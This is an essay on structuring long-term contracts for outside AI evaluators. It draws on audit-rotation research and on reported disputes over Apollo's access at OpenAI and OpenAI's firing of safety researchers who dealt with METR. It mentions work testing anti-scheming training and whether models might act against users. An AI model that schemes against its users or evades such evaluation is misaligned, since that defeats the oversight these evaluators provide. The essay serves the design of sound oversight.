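Some AI evaluators have already worked with the developers they assess. Before their current pilot, Apollo Research worked with OpenAI to stress-test OpenAI's anti-scheming training. This gives Apollo a head start, but it also means Apollo is assessing a company it has done joint research with.

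### Evidence from compulsory rotation

The closest match to a five-year evaluation contract comes from Italy, which has required companies to change audit firms periodically since the 1970s. For much of that time, a company appointed its auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice. The auditor therefore had a renewal to win in its first two terms but not in its third.

*Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta, 2016) compared these terms and found that auditors were strictest in the third term. Experience could explain part of this, because an auditor in its eighth year knows its client well. But most of the learning presumably happens in the first few years, so the finding fits the theory that the prospect of renewal makes auditors lenient.

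Mandatory rotation also has drawbacks. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), by Cameran and three colleagues, found that newly appointed auditors in Italy spent about 17% more hours than normal in their first year but charged about 16% less. They later recovered the discount by charging more than normal, much as DeAngelo's model predicts. The quality of the accounts was lower in the first three years after a change of auditor.

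South Korean regulators have assigned auditors to some companies. Jeong-Bon Kim and Cheong Yi found in *Does Auditor Designation by the Regulatory Authority Improve Audit Quality?* (2009) that companies made less aggressive accounting choices when regulators picked the auditor. The result is more impressive because regulators mostly picked auditors for companies they already distrusted. Under a rule that took effect in 2020, many Korean companies choose their own auditor for six years and then have to accept the regulator's choice for three.

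Since 2016 the EU has generally required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years. Member states can extend this to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or to 24 if two firms do the audit together. The EU changed several other audit rules at the same time, so it is hard to tell what the limit has achieved. EU law also protects auditors during their term by allowing companies to dismiss them only on proper grounds, which don't include disagreements about accounting or audit methods.

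None of this research tests a five-year contract for AI evaluation, and much of it measures audit quality by accounting adjustments, which are only a rough indicator. Still, the Italian and Korean results both suggest that who controls the next appointment matters more than the length of the current one.

### The 15% threshold

The international ethics code for accountants deals with dependence on one client separately from the length of the relationship. If a listed company or other client of public interest accounts for more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must tell the people who oversee the client's accounts. It must also consider having an outside accountant review the audit before it issues its opinion. After five years above 15%, the firm normally has to give up the client.

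The invented evaluator is far above this threshold. Four engagements for one developer at $2.5 million each come to $10 million, half of the evaluator's $20 million in fees. To bring that developer's share down to 15%, the evaluator would need about $67 million in total fees, or 27 engagements a year, and there may not be that much work available.

But the code's first response is an outside review, which AI evaluators could adopt immediately. A small evaluator that can't find more clients can at least have someone from another organisation read its evidence before it publishes. The five-year limit would be harder to adopt while so few evaluators can do the work, because a developer might not find a suitable replacement.

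### What guaranteed payment leaves to the developer

A developer that has promised to pay for five years can still decide what the evaluator sees. After a harsh report in year one, it could offer only its less important models or take weeks to approve requests, so that the evaluator receives every payment but learns very little.

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI shows that an evaluator and a developer can disagree about the scope of an assessment. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, December 2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the work. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI had said that Apollo would get models, training records,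 monitoring information, staff support and computing. Apollo may therefore be unable to say whether the models would act against users, and a longer contract on the same terms wouldn't change that.

Control over staffing also matters more in a long contract. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a developer that can veto every replacement could gradually shape the evaluator's team. If a fifth of the team leaves each year, about two-thirds of the original members will be gone after five years.

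Evaluators also depend on what the developer's employees are willing to tell them. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". A dispute that became public in October 2026 may have made OpenAI's employees more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing.

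Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI disputes their account. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared, a research leader wrote that the company doesn't fire people for raising concerns. The research leader also strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, including keeping the promise to embed outside evaluators. METR declined to comment. The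 public evidence doesn't establish which account is correct.

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR in November, though it was narrower than METR had proposed. The effect on employees may last longer. CNBC reported that Balesni wrote that former colleagues worried someone would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals, employees who don't know those reasons may decide that talking to an evaluator isn't worth the risk.

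Clear rules about working with outside evaluators would help. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the researchers' request that OpenAI set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An evaluation contract could include such rules and forbid the developer to punish anyone who follows them, though it couldn't make nervous employees speak frankly.

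### Protection from better evaluators

A contract that stops a developer from dismissing a strict evaluator also stops it from replacing a poor one. In *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (1987), Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed that a buyer and its existing supplier may agree on a cancellation fee that keeps out a more efficient rival, because the rival would have to beat the existing supplier's offer by more than the fee.

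For instance, a new evaluator's methods might be worth $2 million a year more to the developer than the current evaluator's. If the current contract has three years left, switching would gain the developer $6 million. With a cancellation fee of $8 million, the developer would stay with the weaker evaluator. A fee below $6 million would make switching worthwhile, but would also make it cheaper to dismiss an evaluator for a harsh report.

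This is a bigger problem for AI than for financial audits, because a method that works at the start of a five-year contract may be obsolete after one year. The incumbent evaluator also knows the developer's systems by then, which would give it an advantage even in an open competition.

Compulsory rotation doesn't necessarily help newcomers. When the EU rules required the largest British companies to start changing auditors, most moved from one of the four biggest audit firms to another. AI developers could likewise rotate among METR, Apollo and Transluce for years without hiring anyone new.

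### Contract terms that would help

Each of these terms answers one of the dangers above:

| Term | Danger it answers |
|---|---|
| No early cancellation, except for proven misconduct or repeated poor work | The developer drops an evaluator after a harsh report |
| Outside assignment and renewal | The evaluator softens reports as the contract nears its end |
| Publication rights | The developer keeps paying but hides the findings or the evidence |
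| Quality review by a second team | The evaluator grows careless or too friendly with the developer |
| A cap on fees from one developer | The evaluator can't afford to lose its largest client |
| Places for new evaluators | The incumbent keeps out better rivals |

The ban on early cancellation should cover access as well as payment. If the developer cut the agreed access by more than a set amount, this could count as cancellation, and the developer would have to pay the full fee. An arbitrator would have to decide whether access had been cut that far, and whether an evaluator's work was bad enough to justify ending the contract. Otherwise a developer could get out of the contract by calling any report it disliked poor work.

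Outside assignment is probably the most valuable provision and the one developers would resist most. In the Gujarat trial, it was part of the reform that made auditors more truthful. If a developer insists on choosing its own evaluator, the next best arrangement is a single non-renewable term, after which the evaluator may not work for that developer for a few years. That waiting period would put some financial strain on an evaluator with only four possible clients.

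Publication rights should let the evaluator describe what it asked for, what the developer refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo and Transluce have already negotiated versions of these rights with OpenAI, so the demand is realistic. The developer needs a chance to correct errors before publication, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends allowing this without letting the developer influence the conclusions.

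For quality review, the same paper proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that inspects American audit firms, that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. Until one exists, a second evaluator could recheck a random sample of reports each year. The reviews should be most frequent in the last two years of a contract, when the evaluator has the most to gain from leniency. Like readiness tests, the reviews need judges whom neither side controls. The contract could also require the evaluator to change its lead researchers every two or three years, with some overlap so that their knowledge isn't lost.

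A fee cap of 15% would currently exclude most specialist evaluators. A cap of 40%, falling by five points a year, would reach 15% after five years and give evaluators time to find other clients. An evaluator above the cap could continue if an outside reviewer checked its reports before publication.

New evaluators need paid work before they can compete for a whole contract. A developer that spends $10 million a year on evaluation could commit $8 million a year to an experienced evaluator for five years and reserve the other $2 million for one-year contracts with newcomers. Some newcomers could repeat part of the experienced evaluator's work, which would also check its quality. The outside body that assigns evaluators should choose the newcomers too, because a developer that chose them could pressure the experienced evaluator by threatening to replace it with a friendlier one.
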